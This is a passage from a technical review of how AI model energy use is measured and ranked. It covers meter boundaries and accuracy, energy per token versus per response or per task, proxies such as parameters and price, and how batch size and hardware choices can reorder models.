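This reversal concerns hardware, and the order of the models was almost the same on every machine. But metering more of the equipment can reorder models too, because the rest of a server draws nearly constant power whatever the GPU is doing. In the chat test by Luo and colleagues, it drew 523 watts at one request per second and 573 watts at 16. If one model takes 10 seconds at 600 watts of GPU power and another takes 14 seconds at 400 watts, the slower model uses less GPU energy, 5,600 joules against 6,000. With another 500 watts for the rest of the server, the slower model uses more energy in total, 12,600 joules against 11,000.

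If server power is constant, this can happen only if the model that uses less GPU energy also takes longer to run. Anyone with the GPU energy and running time of both models can check for it.

### Converting figures to a common boundary

Published figures rarely cover the same things, so Bahi built a procedure for converting them. Each of the 134 estimates in his database, TokWatt, has five flags that record whether it includes the accelerators, the rest of the server, idle machines, data-centre overhead and manufacture. Of the 132 estimates with an energy value, 127 include the accelerators and 112 the rest of the server, but only one fully includes idle machines. Five don't specify what they cover, among them the 0.34 Wh per ChatGPT query that OpenAI's chief executive published in 2025.

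The common boundary is the server plus data-centre overhead. The conversion has three cases:

- If the source counted the accelerators but not the rest of the server, multiply by 1.72. This is Google's 0.24 Wh divided by its 0.14 Wh.
- If it counted the server but not the overhead, multiply by 1.13. This is the median of four PUE values, 1.09 for Google and assumed values of 1.12 for Microsoft, 1.14 for Amazon and 1.27 for DeepSeek.
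- Otherwise, leave the figure alone.

Qwen 3 32B used 95 joules, or 0.026 Wh, per conversational answer in ML.ENERGY's tests. That figure covers only the GPU, so it should be multiplied by 1.72, which gives 163 joules, or 0.045 Wh. The 1.72 already includes Google's overhead, so multiplying by 1.13 as well would count that overhead twice.

The factor of 1.72 includes Google's idle machines, which Bahi's common boundary is supposed to leave out. Without them the factor is about 1.57, which converts 95 joules at the GPU to 149 joules. The server that Luo and colleagues tested gives a higher figure. At their heaviest chat load, the GPUs used 58% of the server's power, so 95 joules at the GPU would mean 164 at the server and, with a PUE of 1.13, 185 in total. It is reasonable to report the converted figure as "roughly 150 to 185 joules".

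Bahi tested the factor on Google's numbers. Multiplying the narrow figure of 0.10 Wh by 1.72 gives 0.17 Wh, well short of 0.24 Wh. He attributes the gap to the more efficient data centres behind the 0.10 Wh figure, and Google's data support him. For those data centres, Elsworth and colleagues list another 0.04 Wh for processors and memory, 0.02 Wh for idle machines and 0.01 Wh for overhead, which brings the total to 0.17 Wh. The factor therefore accounted correctly for the equipment the narrow figure leaves out, but it couldn't adjust for how busy the machines were.

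The choice of factor makes little difference to Bahi's reference values. Only three estimates needed the factor of 1.72, and replacing it with 2, a rule of thumb some journalists have used, changed none of the seven values he checked.

Using one factor for all models is safe when they did similar work on the same machine under the same load and the reader wants only a rough total. A single factor can't change the models' order, so it can't reveal a reversal like the one in the 10-second and 14-second example.

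Scaling up a GPU reading by a fixed factor is not safe across different hardware. Getting from the GPU to the package alone takes a factor of 1.69 on the GB10 but 1.125 on the GH200. Scaling is also unsafe when the processor does much of the work. While the coding agent in the tests by Luo and colleagues ran its tools, GPU power fell from about 800 watts to 150 and the processors stayed busy. The same problem affects models that process images and video, because their GPUs often wait for the processor. For such work, measuring the server is better than scaling up a GPU reading.

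### How accurate the meters are

Once the boundary is fixed, the choice of meter is usually obvious. In *TokenPowerBench*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues read GPU power through NVIDIA's software interface, NVML, and processor and memory power through Intel's equivalent, RAPL. They measure the whole server with its built-in management sensors or a metered power strip in the rack. Kim and colleagues say that, in general, meters further from the chip give more accurate totals but make it harder to tell which component used the energy.

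A power analyser at the wall socket, as in MLPerf Power, also captures the losses in the machine's power supply. Niu and colleagues object that such precision instruments are expensive and hard for other laboratories to copy. A much cheaper meter may be enough for a single workstation. Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, used a type of household plug-in meter that costs less than 10 euros and pointed a camera at its display.

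#### The GPU's own sensor

Most rankings rely on the sensor built into the GPU. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs. When they had physical access to a card, they compared its readings with those of an external meter wired between the power supply and the card. They found an error of about ±5%, rather than the ±5 watts NVIDIA had stated. On a GPU drawing 700 watts, a 5% error is 35 watts.

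The measurement error is nearly constant for any one card, so two models tested on the same card can be compared even though both figures may be 5% too high. But readings from two cards of the same type can be off in opposite directions and differ by 10% for identical work.

Timing causes larger errors. The sensor on the A100 and H100 averages power over only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. Readings for one program that ran for about a third of a second on an A100 ranged from 80 to 200 watts. Some settings instead return an average over the past second, so the reading for a short program includes power used by whatever ran before it.

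Yang and colleagues ran nine workloads once each, and the uncorrected energy readings were wrong by 39% on average. They then repeated each program 32 times or for at least five seconds, inserted short delays so that the sensor caught different parts of it, ran four separate trials and discarded the readings from the start. This reduced the average error to 5%, about the lowest the sensor's hardware allows.

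These timing errors should hardly affect leaderboards that keep a GPU busy for minutes at a time. They matter much more when measuring a single request, or when separating prefill from decode if prefill takes less than a tenth of a second. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) recommends the GPU's running energy counter for these cases, because the difference between two readings does not depend on one-second averages. The alternative is to run a longer test. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that researchers have lengthened their programs by several orders of magnitude to collect enough samples, which can make the test less realistic.

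Power readings can also be mislabeled. Yang and colleagues found that the GH200's "instant" GPU power reading included the CPU, while its "average" reading did not.

#### CodeCarbon and similar software

CodeCarbon, the tool behind the AI Energy Score, combines sensor readings with assumptions. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) gives its formula as

E = (E_GPU + E_CPU + E_memory) × PUE

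where the memory term is an assumed 3 watts for every 8 GB. For the 256 GB server that Luo and colleagues used, this rule would give 96 watts, when the sensors showed 14. If CodeCarbon can't read the hardware at all, it assumes half the rated maximum power, according to *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026).

Fischer checked CodeCarbon against his plug-in meter with 30 image classifiers and 20 language models on one workstation with an RTX 4090 GPU. CodeCarbon's estimates tracked the differences between models fairly well but were consistently 20% to 30% too low, because they leave out the power supply, the cooling and other parts that have no sensor. The absolute errors were much larger when the image classifiers ran on the CPU alone. One classifier's error was 5,225 joules on the CPU and 12 joules on the GPU.

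This finding matters for studies that present CodeCarbon's total as the energy of the whole machine. It does not mean that the AI Energy Score is 20% to 30% too low, because that score covers only GPU energy and the missing parts are outside its scope.

#### Rated maximum power

Some studies estimate a model's energy use by multiplying its running time by the GPU's maximum rated power, instead of measuring the power drawn. Chung, Liu and colleagues compared such estimates with measurements and found that the estimates were nearly always too high. The largest overestimate was for CodeGemma 2B, a small model for writing code, whose estimated energy on an H100 was 4.1 times the measured energy. If the GPU was rated at 700 watts, it was drawing about 170 watts on average.

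These estimates are too high, and they also make comparisons between models unfair. They are nearly right for image generators, which run close to maximum power, but they make language models look less efficient than they are.

Fischer compared the estimates with the energy of the whole workstation and found that they ranged from 40% too low to 40% too high. The estimates assumed that the GPU drew 300 watts, which was too much for the smallest models and too little for the largest, which pushed the whole machine to 534 watts. An estimate can therefore look accurate for a mid-sized model only because the overstated GPU power makes up for the power of the equipment it leaves out.

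With published data, a reader can often spot these problems by dividing energy by running time to get the average power:

| Method | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Wall analyser | Small models all show similar power, because the idle draw of the machine dominates; other programs on the machine raise the total |
| GPU sensor, short runs | Repeats of the same request scatter widely, and the scatter shrinks as runs get longer |
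| GPU sensor, different cards | One card reads higher than another of the same type by a steady percentage, whatever the model |
| CodeCarbon total | The total is well below a wall reading; processor or memory power stays exactly constant during the run |
| Rated maximum power | Every model on a given GPU shows exactly the same power, so the energy ranking is just a ranking by speed |

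## Choosing what to divide the energy by

A meter gives the total energy of a test run, and a ranking divides that total by some amount of work. For language models the usual choices are the token and the whole response. They can put the same two models in opposite orders, because

energy per response = energy per token × tokens per response

A model can use less energy per token than another but more per answer. Suppose model C uses 0.2 joules per token and model D uses 0.3. If C takes 900 tokens to answer a typical question and D takes 400, C uses 180 joules per answer and D uses 120. If the answers are equally good, a company running a help desk should choose D.

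### Qwen 3 32B on two tasks

Chung, Wu and colleagues published both factors for Qwen 3 32B on a single B200 GPU, with reasoning off for conversation and on for problem solving.

| | Conversation | Problem solving | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest batch size | 512 | 128 | 0.25 |
| Mean tokens per answer | 627 | 7,035 | 11 |
| Energy per token at batch size 128 | 0.209 J | 0.312 J | 1.5 |
| Energy per token at largest batch size | 0.151 J | 0.312 J | 2.1 |
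| Energy per answer | 95 J | 2,192 J | 23 |

An answer takes 23 times as much energy in problem solving as in conversation but only twice as much per token, so energy per token alone understates the difference.

Multiplying the printed figures, 0.312 × 7,035, gives 2,195 rather than the printed 2,192. Rounding can explain the difference, since any value from 0.3115 to 0.3125 appears as 0.312 and the product could be from 2,191 to 2,198. ML.ENERGY calculates energy per answer with this same multiplication, presumably before rounding, so 2,192 is the number to quote.

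The row for batch size 128 helps explain why the energy per token doubled. At equal batch sizes, the longer texts raise it by a factor of 1.5, because the GPU has to read a larger KV cache for every new token. The remaining factor of 1.4 comes from the smaller batch.

Other models follow the same pattern. Across all models tested on the B200, conversational answers averaged 717 tokens and used an average of 184 joules, while problem-solving answers averaged 6,988 tokens and 4,625 joules.

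### Verbosity and tokenizers

Models also differ in how much they write in response to the same prompts. In ML.ENERGY's tests, Mistral Large's answers were 36% longer than Mixtral 8×7B's. To match Mixtral's energy per answer, Mistral Large would have to use about 26% less energy per token, which is unlikely for a much larger model.

Energy per response accounts for differences in response length, but it favors models that give short answers. Chung, Liu and colleagues note that people tend to prefer longer answers, so users may like the lower-energy model less. Neither energy per token nor energy per response measures whether the answer is right, which takes a separate measure such as energy per correct answer.

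A token is also a different amount of text in different models, because each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) found that the word "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes between four and nine tokens depending on the tokenizer. They then ran ten tokenizers on 50 samples of each of eight kinds of text, with at least 1,000 characters per sample. For most kinds, including essays, code and web pages, the number of characters per token differed by about 20% to 50% between tokenizers. For digits and emojis it differed by 100%.

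Many estimates assume that a token is about 0.75 words. Roberts and colleagues found that the DeepSeek and Mistral tokenizers average closer to 0.6 words per token for the 10,000 most common English words. Token counts estimated from word counts with the 0.75 rule would therefore be about a fifth too low for those models. For words picked at random from a dictionary, the average was 0.35 to 0.45.

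The problem is much worse in some other languages. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) reports that token counts for identical text varied by a factor of 1.22 between tokenizers in English, but by more than 5 in Tamil and Khmer. A Tamil text took 7.65 times as many tokens as the same content in English with the Llama 3 vocabulary, and 1.47 times as many with Gemma 3's. For programming languages, the spread between tokenizers was never more than 1.21, so someone choosing a coding assistant can mostly ignore the issue, unlike someone setting up a Tamil chat service.

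Energy per token makes models with short tokens look more efficient than they are, because these models split the same answer into more pieces. Suppose two models write the same 1,200-character answer. The first fits four characters into each token and uses 0.30 joules per token, so the answer takes 300 tokens and 90 joules. The second fits three characters into each token and uses 0.25 joules per token, so the answer takes 400 tokens and 100 joules. The second model uses more energy for the same answer, even though it uses less per token.

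Language researchers had the same problem when comparing how well models predict text. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) credits a 2019 note by Mielke with the general rule that a figure is comparable between tokenizers if its denominator does not depend on how the text was split. Joules per 1,000 characters meets that condition, and comes to 75 for the first model and 83 for the second. But it corrects only for the tokenizer, so every extra sentence from a wordy model still counts in its favor. Energy per response needs no correction for the tokenizer or for wordiness, because the total already includes the energy used for every extra token.

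### When energy per token is the right figure

Energy per token works well when the number of tokens per response hardly changes. If the same model runs on two GPUs with the same prompts and sampling settings, its answers should have about the same average length on both, so the ratio of energy per token is about the same as the ratio of energy per answer. The same applies to two batch sizes on one GPU.

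Energy per token is also the natural unit for planning capacity, because its inverse is the number of tokens per second that each watt provides. Chung, Wu and colleagues treat this throughput per watt as a critical figure for data centres with a fixed power supply. With one megawatt of GPU power, Qwen 3 32B at 0.151 joules per token could generate about 6.6 million tokens a second, or roughly 10,500 conversational answers. On the problem-solving task, the same megawatt would give 3.2 million tokens a second, but only about 456 answers. A planner needs both the energy per token and the number of tokens per answer, because traffic is usually forecast in requests.

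Some researchers divide energy by tokens because their test sets differ in size. *Green AI: Cost of LLM-Based Code Completion* (2026) does this to compare results across programming languages. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters used 2.76 joules per token on Python problems and 2.75 on Rust problems, so the unit removes the effect of workload size. But the model solved 35% of the Python problems on the first attempt and only 20% of the Rust problems, a difference that energy per token doesn't reflect.

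### Images, videos and agent tasks

The usual unit for image and video generators is one finished picture or clip, but these are comparable only if the outputs are similar. Chung, Wu and colleagues measured between 26,000 and 1.16 million joules (7 to 322 Wh) per video. HunyuanVideo used the most, generating 129 frames at 720p. CogVideoX 1.5, with 5 billion parameters, used more energy than the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1, largely because its frames had 2.6 times as many pixels. A ranking per clip should therefore list the resolution and number of frames alongside the energy.

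Choosing a divisor is harder for agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a database or a test program and reading the results before deciding what to do next. One request can set off hundreds of model calls, but the user wants the finished task.

Output tokens are a particularly poor unit for agents, which read far more than they write. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) analysed 3,829 calls by coding agents. The typical call, built from the medians, wrote 387 tokens and reread 143,098 that the server had already processed and cached. Rereading a cached token takes much less energy than processing a new one, but nobody outside the providers knows how much less. One analysis that Bahi collected assumes 1,950 Wh per million output tokens, 390 per million new input tokens and 39 per million cached ones. With those values, the typical call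 uses about 6.7 Wh, of which rereading accounts for 84% and writing for 11%. Another analysis in his database uses a range of 1% to 25% for the energy of a cached token relative to a new one. With that range and the other values unchanged, rereading would account for between a third and 93% of the total.

Luo and colleagues metered a whole server while an agent fixed bugs in real software projects. Each task took 2,989 kilojoules on average, or about 830 Wh. That is 58.4 joules per output token, 63 times the 0.92 joules in their busiest chat test. Estimating the task's energy from the chat figure would give about 13 Wh.

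Most of that gap seems to come from the agent having the server to itself. The mathematics problems also ran one at a time, and they took 29.8 joules per token, or 32 times the chat figure. The agent's growing text and its waiting for tools add roughly another factor of two. An agent that shared its server with many others would probably use far less than 830 Wh. Bahi's reference value for a task delegated to a coding agent is 150 Wh, but it comes from one person's usage logs and an assumed energy per token, so it is weak evidence of what an agent would use on a shared server.

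#### Energy per completed task

Abkin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents*, extended the identity to agents:

energy per completed task = energy per token × tokens per completed task × (total energy / energy during model calls)

The last factor adds the energy the machine uses while tools run or the agent waits. The tokens and energy of failed attempts also count, so an agent that fails often has a higher figure.

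They used this to compare 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B on 29 tasks, from database queries to bug fixes, and measured the energy used by the GPU and processors of a machine that ran one request at a time. In one task, the agent had to summarise sales by customer segment. The 4-bit version used 14% less energy per token. It could therefore have used up to 16% more tokens for the same energy, but it used 59% more. Its last factor was 0.94 times that of the 8-bit version, so it used 29% more energy per completed task (0.86 × 1.59 × 0.94). Both versions completed the task all ten times, so the extra energy came entirely from longer attempts.

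The 4-bit version used less energy per token on almost all of the 29 tasks, saving 6% to 16% on average depending on the test conditions. Abkin and colleagues repeated the comparison with higher limits on the agent's steps and with a second model. In each of the three sets of results, the version that used less energy per token used more energy per task on eight to ten tasks. Random variation between runs could explain all but three of these reversals in each set. In those larger reversals, the 4-bit version used a median of 66% more energy per completed task, and 3.5 times as much in the worst case. The agent used the extra tokens on badly formed tool calls, wrong answers and rerunning tests that had already passed.

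Reversals happen on some tasks but not most, and a developer can't tell from the energy per token which ones. The two versions here are the same model with different rounding, and two unrelated models will usually differ more in how they approach a task.

"One agent task" can also refer to tasks that use very different amounts of energy. The median attempt in these tests used 2 to 7 kilojoules (0.6 to 1.9 Wh), several hundred times less than the bug fixes that Luo and colleagues measured.

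| Unit | Suitable for | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Comparing GPUs or server settings for one model; planning capacity | Tokenizer, text lengths, batch size |
| 1,000 characters | Comparing models with different tokenizers on the same text | Language and kind of text |
| Response | Comparing models on single requests | Prompts, mean answer length, reasoning mode |
| Image or video | Comparing generators | Resolution, number of steps, number of frames |
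| Completed task | Comparing agents | The tasks, the tools, the limits on steps, the share completed |

### Parameters, operations and running time as proxies

Measuring energy requires access to the hardware, so many comparisons use a proxy that is easier to get and supposedly rises and falls with energy. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compared parameter count, arithmetic operations and speed, and found that they rank the same models differently. A model that reuses one set of parameters in every layer has few parameters but does as much arithmetic as an ordinary model, while a mixture of experts has many parameters but does relatively little arithmetic. Among image classifiers, the EfficientNet family gave the best accuracy for a given number of parameters or operations, but Swin Transformers gave the best accuracy for a given speed.

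ViT-Base, an image classifier that cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token, shows that a version of a model with more parameters can be faster. With patches 8 pixels wide, it has 86.5 million parameters, does 78.5 billion operations per picture and takes 7.17 milliseconds. With patches 64 pixels wide, it has 95.3 million parameters but does only 0.93 billion operations and takes 0.11 milliseconds, which makes it about 65 times faster.

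Operation counts don't determine speed either. A model with many layers has to run the layers one after another, while a wide model with the same number of operations can run more of its operations at once. Dehghani and colleagues found that the proxies mostly agree within one family of models and recommended reporting all of them. They compared the proxies with one another but did not test them against energy.

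Of the three, running time has the strongest case as a proxy for energy use. *Towards Sustainable NLP* (2025) found it reliable for open models on local machines. On a single machine, average power often varies much less than running time. In the chat tests by Luo and colleagues, the server's power rose by only 16% between the lightest and heaviest loads, while tokens per second rose 3.7-fold. The proxy fails when comparing different machines. In Yang and Armour's tests, the GB10 desktop computer took much longer than the RTX PRO 6000 but used less GPU energy.

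Parameter count predicted energy use poorly in the same study. The rank correlation between active parameters and energy was only 0.28 to 0.52 across the three reference machines. Size does help to predict energy per token, one of the two factors. Among the dense Qwen 3 models that Chung, Wu and colleagues tested, energy per token rose steadily from 8 to 14 to 32 billion parameters. But size doesn't predict how much a model will write or how many steps it will take. In *Engineering Sustainable Agents*, a 2026 comparison of models for developer workflows, two models with about 7 billion parameters differed 6.4-fold in average energy per run.

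### Token counts as a proxy

Token count captures answer length and does better, with a rank correlation with energy of 0.70 to 0.79 in Yang and Armour's data. Ranking by tokens still put 18% to 24% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The correlation also overstates how useful token counts are. Much of it exists because models with reasoning on write far more tokens than models with reasoning off. Within either group, energy per token varies about as much as token count, and across the whole set, energy per token and token count are almost unrelated. A buyer who has already decided against reasoning therefore learns much less from token counts than the correlation suggests.

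Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-E2B, both without reasoning, generated almost the same number of tokens on an RTX 5090, but Gemma-3-12B used 23 times as much energy. Its larger size is part of the reason. Memory is probably another, because at 16 bits its 12 billion parameters take up about 24 of the card's 32 GB, which leaves little room for the KV cache and so limits the batch size.

Errors like these change which models a buyer would shortlist. Yang and Armour drew the Pareto front for accuracy and energy on each of the three machines, then redrew it with tokens in place of energy. Of the 25 configurations on the energy fronts, only 10 were also on the token fronts. The other 15 include Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which generates many tokens but uses little energy for each. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct was added to a token front because it generates relatively few tokens, although each takes roughly 3 joules.

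### Price as a proxy

The price per token, which every commercial provider publishes, is a proxy with the same weakness as energy per token, because the bill also depends on the number of tokens. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on nine tasks. In 21.8% of the pairs, the model with the lower list price cost more in total, by up to 28 times. A revised version with 12 tasks put the share at 32%. Abkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's advice that developers of coding agents measure what a task costs, for the same reason.

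The total bill avoids that problem, but it still measures money rather than energy. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that list prices for open models do not consistently follow total or active parameter counts, and that many cluster near the model developer's own price. Electricity is also a small part of a provider's costs. For the four machines that Yang and Armour compared, the GPUs needed to match the speed of one RTX PRO 6000 cost $24,000 to $34,000, and their electricity cost $500 to $1,700 a year. A provider could therefore halve its energy use and have little reason to change its prices.

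## Fixing the hardware and the serving conditions

A model's energy per response still depends on the machine and on how the server runs. Batch size usually has the largest effect, but the delay users will accept, the type and number of GPUs, the number format and the serving software also matter. None of these affects every model equally, so changing one can change the order of a ranking as well as the energy figures.

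### What batch size does

In tests by Chung, Wu and colleagues, larger batches cut energy per token by up to three- to fivefold, but each token took longer to generate. Energy per token fell because the number of tokens generated per second rose faster than the GPUs' power draw.

The energy saving from larger batches levels off at different batch sizes for different models. Qwen 3 Coder 30B A3B, on one B200, was close to its lowest energy per token at a batch size of about 512. DeepSeek R1, on eight B200s, was still using less energy per token with each increase in batch size when it ran out of memory, so extra memory would reduce its energy per token much more than Qwen's.

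Most of the energy saved by batching comes from the first few requests added to the batch. In *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (2026), raising the batch size from 1 to 8 cut energy per token by more than 80% in nearly every test of four models. Niu and colleagues raised the batch size from 32 to 1,024, which cut energy per token by only a factor of two to three, with modest gains after 256. Running one model at a batch size of 1 and another at 8 therefore distorts a comparison much more than running them at 256 and 1,024.

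Batching helps less when the prompt is long and the answer short. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* includes a test with 10-token answers. Energy per token was 6.3 times lower at a batch size of 16 than at 1 with 512-token prompts, but only 1.17 times lower with prompts of about 4,000 tokens. Almost all the work in such requests is prefill, and a single long prompt can keep a GPU busy. Rankings for classifying long documents probably depend less on batch size than rankings for chat do.

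The batch size in a server's settings is only an upper limit. *SweetSpot* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 1B and found that raising the limit above 128 made no difference when there were 128 requests to serve. With 1,000 requests, lowering the limit from 1,024 to 64 cut peak efficiency by about 60%.

A limit that is too high can also waste energy. If a server accepts more requests than its memory can hold, it has to pause some and resume them later. Chung, Liu and colleagues overloaded a server running Mistral Nemo, and energy per answer generally rose with the overload. It rose most when the server discarded the paused requests' KV caches and had to recompute them. Testers should report both the limit and how many requests actually ran at once.

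### Models that change places

Phi-3 Mini uses less energy than the larger Phi-3 Small at small batch sizes but more at large ones. Chung, Liu and colleagues ran both on one A100 with 40 GB of memory. At two bytes per parameter, Mini's weights take about 8 GB and Small's about 14 GB, which leaves roughly 32 GB and 26 GB for KV caches. Mini's cache takes three times as much memory per token, so Small has room for about 2.4 times as many requests of the same length.

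Mini would rank above Small with small batches but below it on a busy server, and both rankings would be correct for their own conditions. The order reverses only if the service gets enough requests to fill Small's extra room.

Mixture-of-experts models are sensitive to batch size for a different reason. For a single request, the GPU reads only the few experts that each token needs. When many requests run together, their tokens need different experts, so the GPU may have to read most of the model. Yang and Armour estimate that batches of 14 to 131 requests used between 27% and 97% of the experts at each step in two large models they tested.

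Results differ on how this affects the comparison with dense models. In *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations*, Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2025) found that OLMoE, which has about 1 billion active parameters out of 7 billion, used up to 54% more energy than the dense OLMo 1B, with a larger gap at large batch sizes. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* found instead that batching narrowed the gap between the two types of model.

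Software may explain the disagreement. Fernandez and colleagues traced their gap to slow code for the expert layers, which was 20% slower than the equivalent dense code at a batch size of 1 and 63% slower at 8. The other study attributes the gap at small batches to fixed overheads, such as routing tokens to experts, which can be spread across a larger batch. Either way, a comparison between a dense model and a mixture of experts at one batch size is poor evidence of how they compare at another.

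### The dispute over batch size 1

The AI Energy Score tests models one request at a time, which its developers at Hugging Face say keeps the comparison controlled. If testers could choose the batch size, a model might rank well only because its tester chose a better one. A batch size of 1 also needs no queue or scheduler, so the same simple procedure works for chatbots, speech recognisers and image classifiers.

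It also resembles how people use models on their own computers. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 small models on a consumer GPU with 16 GB of memory. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model used up to 8.6 times as much energy per token as the most efficient model. Someone choosing between these models for a home computer would learn little from a test with hundreds of simultaneous requests.

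However, this argument supports testing at batch size 1 on a consumer GPU. The AI Energy Score uses an H100, a data-centre GPU that few people buy to run one query at a time.

The main objection to using a batch size of 1 is that idle hardware dominates the result. Chung, Wu and colleagues argue that it leaves the GPU underused, which inflates the energy figures. *Understanding Efficiency* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2026) reports that an H100 draws around 120 watts even when it is running no calculations. With only one request, the GPU often waits for the CPU to send it more work, so the meter records a lot of energy used while the GPU is idle.

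Measuring at a batch size of 1 can also favor techniques that waste energy on a busy server. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Fernandez and colleagues found that this used up to 29% less energy than ordinary decoding at small batch sizes, when the GPU had spare capacity, but 26% more at a batch size of 128.

#### How large the penalty is

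Yang and Armour measured the penalty on a machine with eight H100s. They tested seven serving configurations: three mixture-of-experts models, each with reasoning on and off, and one dense 70-billion-parameter model. They replayed requests from a mathematics benchmark and a programming benchmark one at a time, keeping the prompts and answers at their original lengths.

Energy per token was on average 6.6 times higher when the GPUs wrote a single answer at a time than under saturated serving, because throughput fell by a factor of 11 while power fell by a factor of only 1.5. The eight GPUs running the mixture-of-experts models still drew 1.7 to 1.9 kilowatts, or more than 200 watts each.

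For ranking models, the spread of the penalty matters more than its average. The penalty ranged from 2.9 to 18.5 times across the 14 combinations of configuration and benchmark. If it were the same for every configuration, measuring at batch size 1 would inflate the figures without changing the ranking. But suppose two models use 10 and 30 joules per token at batch size 1, with penalties of 2.9 and 18.5 respectively. On a saturated server they would use about 3.4 and 1.6 joules per token, so the second model would rank first.

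That example combines the two extremes. Seven configurations on one machine can't show how often such reversals happen, but they rule out converting a batch-size-1 ranking with a single factor.

Delavande and colleagues also found a large difference in energy use on a single GPU. Llama 3.1 8B used 0.12 Wh per request when they ran requests one after another, and 0.0096 Wh on a server with continuous batching. The server's faster software accounts for some of this 12.5-fold reduction.

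They also report a 100-fold reduction when requests arrived exactly 500 milliseconds apart, but this figure is not credible. If each request used 0.0011 Wh (4 joules), the GPU would have drawn an average of 8 watts, far below its idle power.

Batch size 1 suits a ranking for personal devices, and saturated serving suits one for busy services. A service with light or irregular traffic falls between the two, and Yang and Armour warn against applying their saturated figures to it. Testing at batch sizes of 1, 8 and 64 as well as at saturation would show whether the models' ranking changes within that service's usual range of loads.

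### Limits on waiting time

Saturated serving uses less energy per token but makes users wait longer, so a comparison also needs a limit on delay. A time–energy Pareto front shows how much energy a longer wait saves. On ML.ENERGY's front for Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the setting that took 77 milliseconds per token used 44% less energy than the fastest setting.

The delay limit can decide which model ranks first. Suppose two models can each run in a fast or a slow setting:

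| | Fast setting (40 ms per token) | Slow setting (80 ms per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Model E | 0.50 J per token | 0.20 J per token |
| Model F | 0.40 J per token | 0.25 J per token |

If models E and F give equally long answers, F uses less energy under a limit of 50 milliseconds and E uses less under a limit of 100 milliseconds. A ranking that lists only each model's lowest energy use would put E first and mislead anyone who needs fast responses.

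The right kind of time limit depends on the task. Chung, Liu and colleagues limit the time per token for chat, because people read the answer as it appears. For code and images they recommend limiting the total time, since an unfinished program or picture is of little use. A limit on total time also penalizes wordy models, which a per-token limit does not.

Neither limit necessarily includes the time a request spends in the queue. A saturated test always has a queue, but a service that must start answering within a second can't let one build up. It needs spare capacity, so it will run smaller batches and use more energy per token than the front shows.

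### Choosing the number of GPUs

GPT OSS 120B takes up about three quarters of an H100's 80 GB of memory. This leaves so little room for KV caches that Chung, Wu and colleagues could use a batch size of at most 64 on one H100. Adding a second H100 gave the caches at least five times as much room and raised the limit to 2,048. The lowest energy per token fell by 68%, even though two GPUs were drawing power.

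GPT OSS 120B gained nothing from a second B200. One B200 has 180 GB of memory and could already run 3,072 requests at once, so the second only added overhead. In a ranking based on a single H100, GPT OSS 120B would look far less efficient than it is on suitable hardware, while a smaller model would be unaffected.

Adding GPUs without enlarging the batch usually wastes energy, because the GPUs have to keep exchanging intermediate results and each has less work to do. In tests by Chung, Wu and colleagues, adding B200s at a fixed batch size always raised energy per token, and adding H100s raised it in 93% of cases. Fernandez and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B with a batch size of 1 on one, two and four GPUs. Two GPUs cut the response time by 40% but used 29% more energy, and four cut it by 61% but used 55% more.

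The way the GPUs share the work also affects energy use. Niu and colleagues ran Llama 3 405B on 16 H100s. Splitting every layer across all 16 used 19% less energy per token than dividing the layers into four groups and giving each group to four GPUs. In the grouped arrangement, some GPUs sat idle waiting for others to finish.

If a model doesn't fit in GPU memory, the server can keep some of its weights in CPU memory and fetch them as needed. Yang and Armour tried this with two large Qwen models on a GH200, with 57% and 91% of the weights outside GPU memory. The runs took 7 to 19 times as long and used 1.8 to 7.2 times as much energy per token as the trend for models that did fit would predict. Such figures reflect the memory shortage more than the model, so a ranking should exclude them or mark them clearly.

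### Choosing the type of GPU

Newer GPUs usually use less energy, but the comparison is fair only if both GPUs have to meet the same delay limit. Chung, Wu and colleagues compared the B200 with the older H100 at limits of 50, 100 and 250 milliseconds per token. The B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median saving of 35%.

The B200's energy use ranged from 82% less than the H100's to 53% more. The 53% figure came from Qwen 3 30B A3B Thinking at the 50-millisecond limit, which one B200 could meet only with a batch size of 64, while two H100s sharing the work could run 128 requests. With looser limits, the B200 could run larger batches. The study also describes the two H100s as using 53% less energy, which would be a bigger gap and doesn't fit its overall range.

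For image generators, the B200 used less energy than the H100 in 18 of 21 comparisons, but the median saving was only 15%. For video generators, it used less in 11 of 14, with a median saving of 4%. The H100 tended to use less energy when the model was small enough to fit comfortably on it and would leave a B200 underused.

Whether the A100 or the H100 is more energy-efficient also depends on the type of model. In tests by Chung, Liu and colleagues, the time–energy front for Llama 3.1 8B included settings from both GPUs, because memory speed limits decoding and the H100 was only somewhat faster. For the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, the H100 drew much more power but finished so much sooner that it also used less energy than the A100.

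### Choosing the number format

Most developers release their models in BF16, a 16-bit format, and many also release a version in FP8, which uses 8 bits. FP8 halves the memory the weights need, and many newer GPUs can calculate faster in it. But the server has to do extra work to convert numbers between formats.

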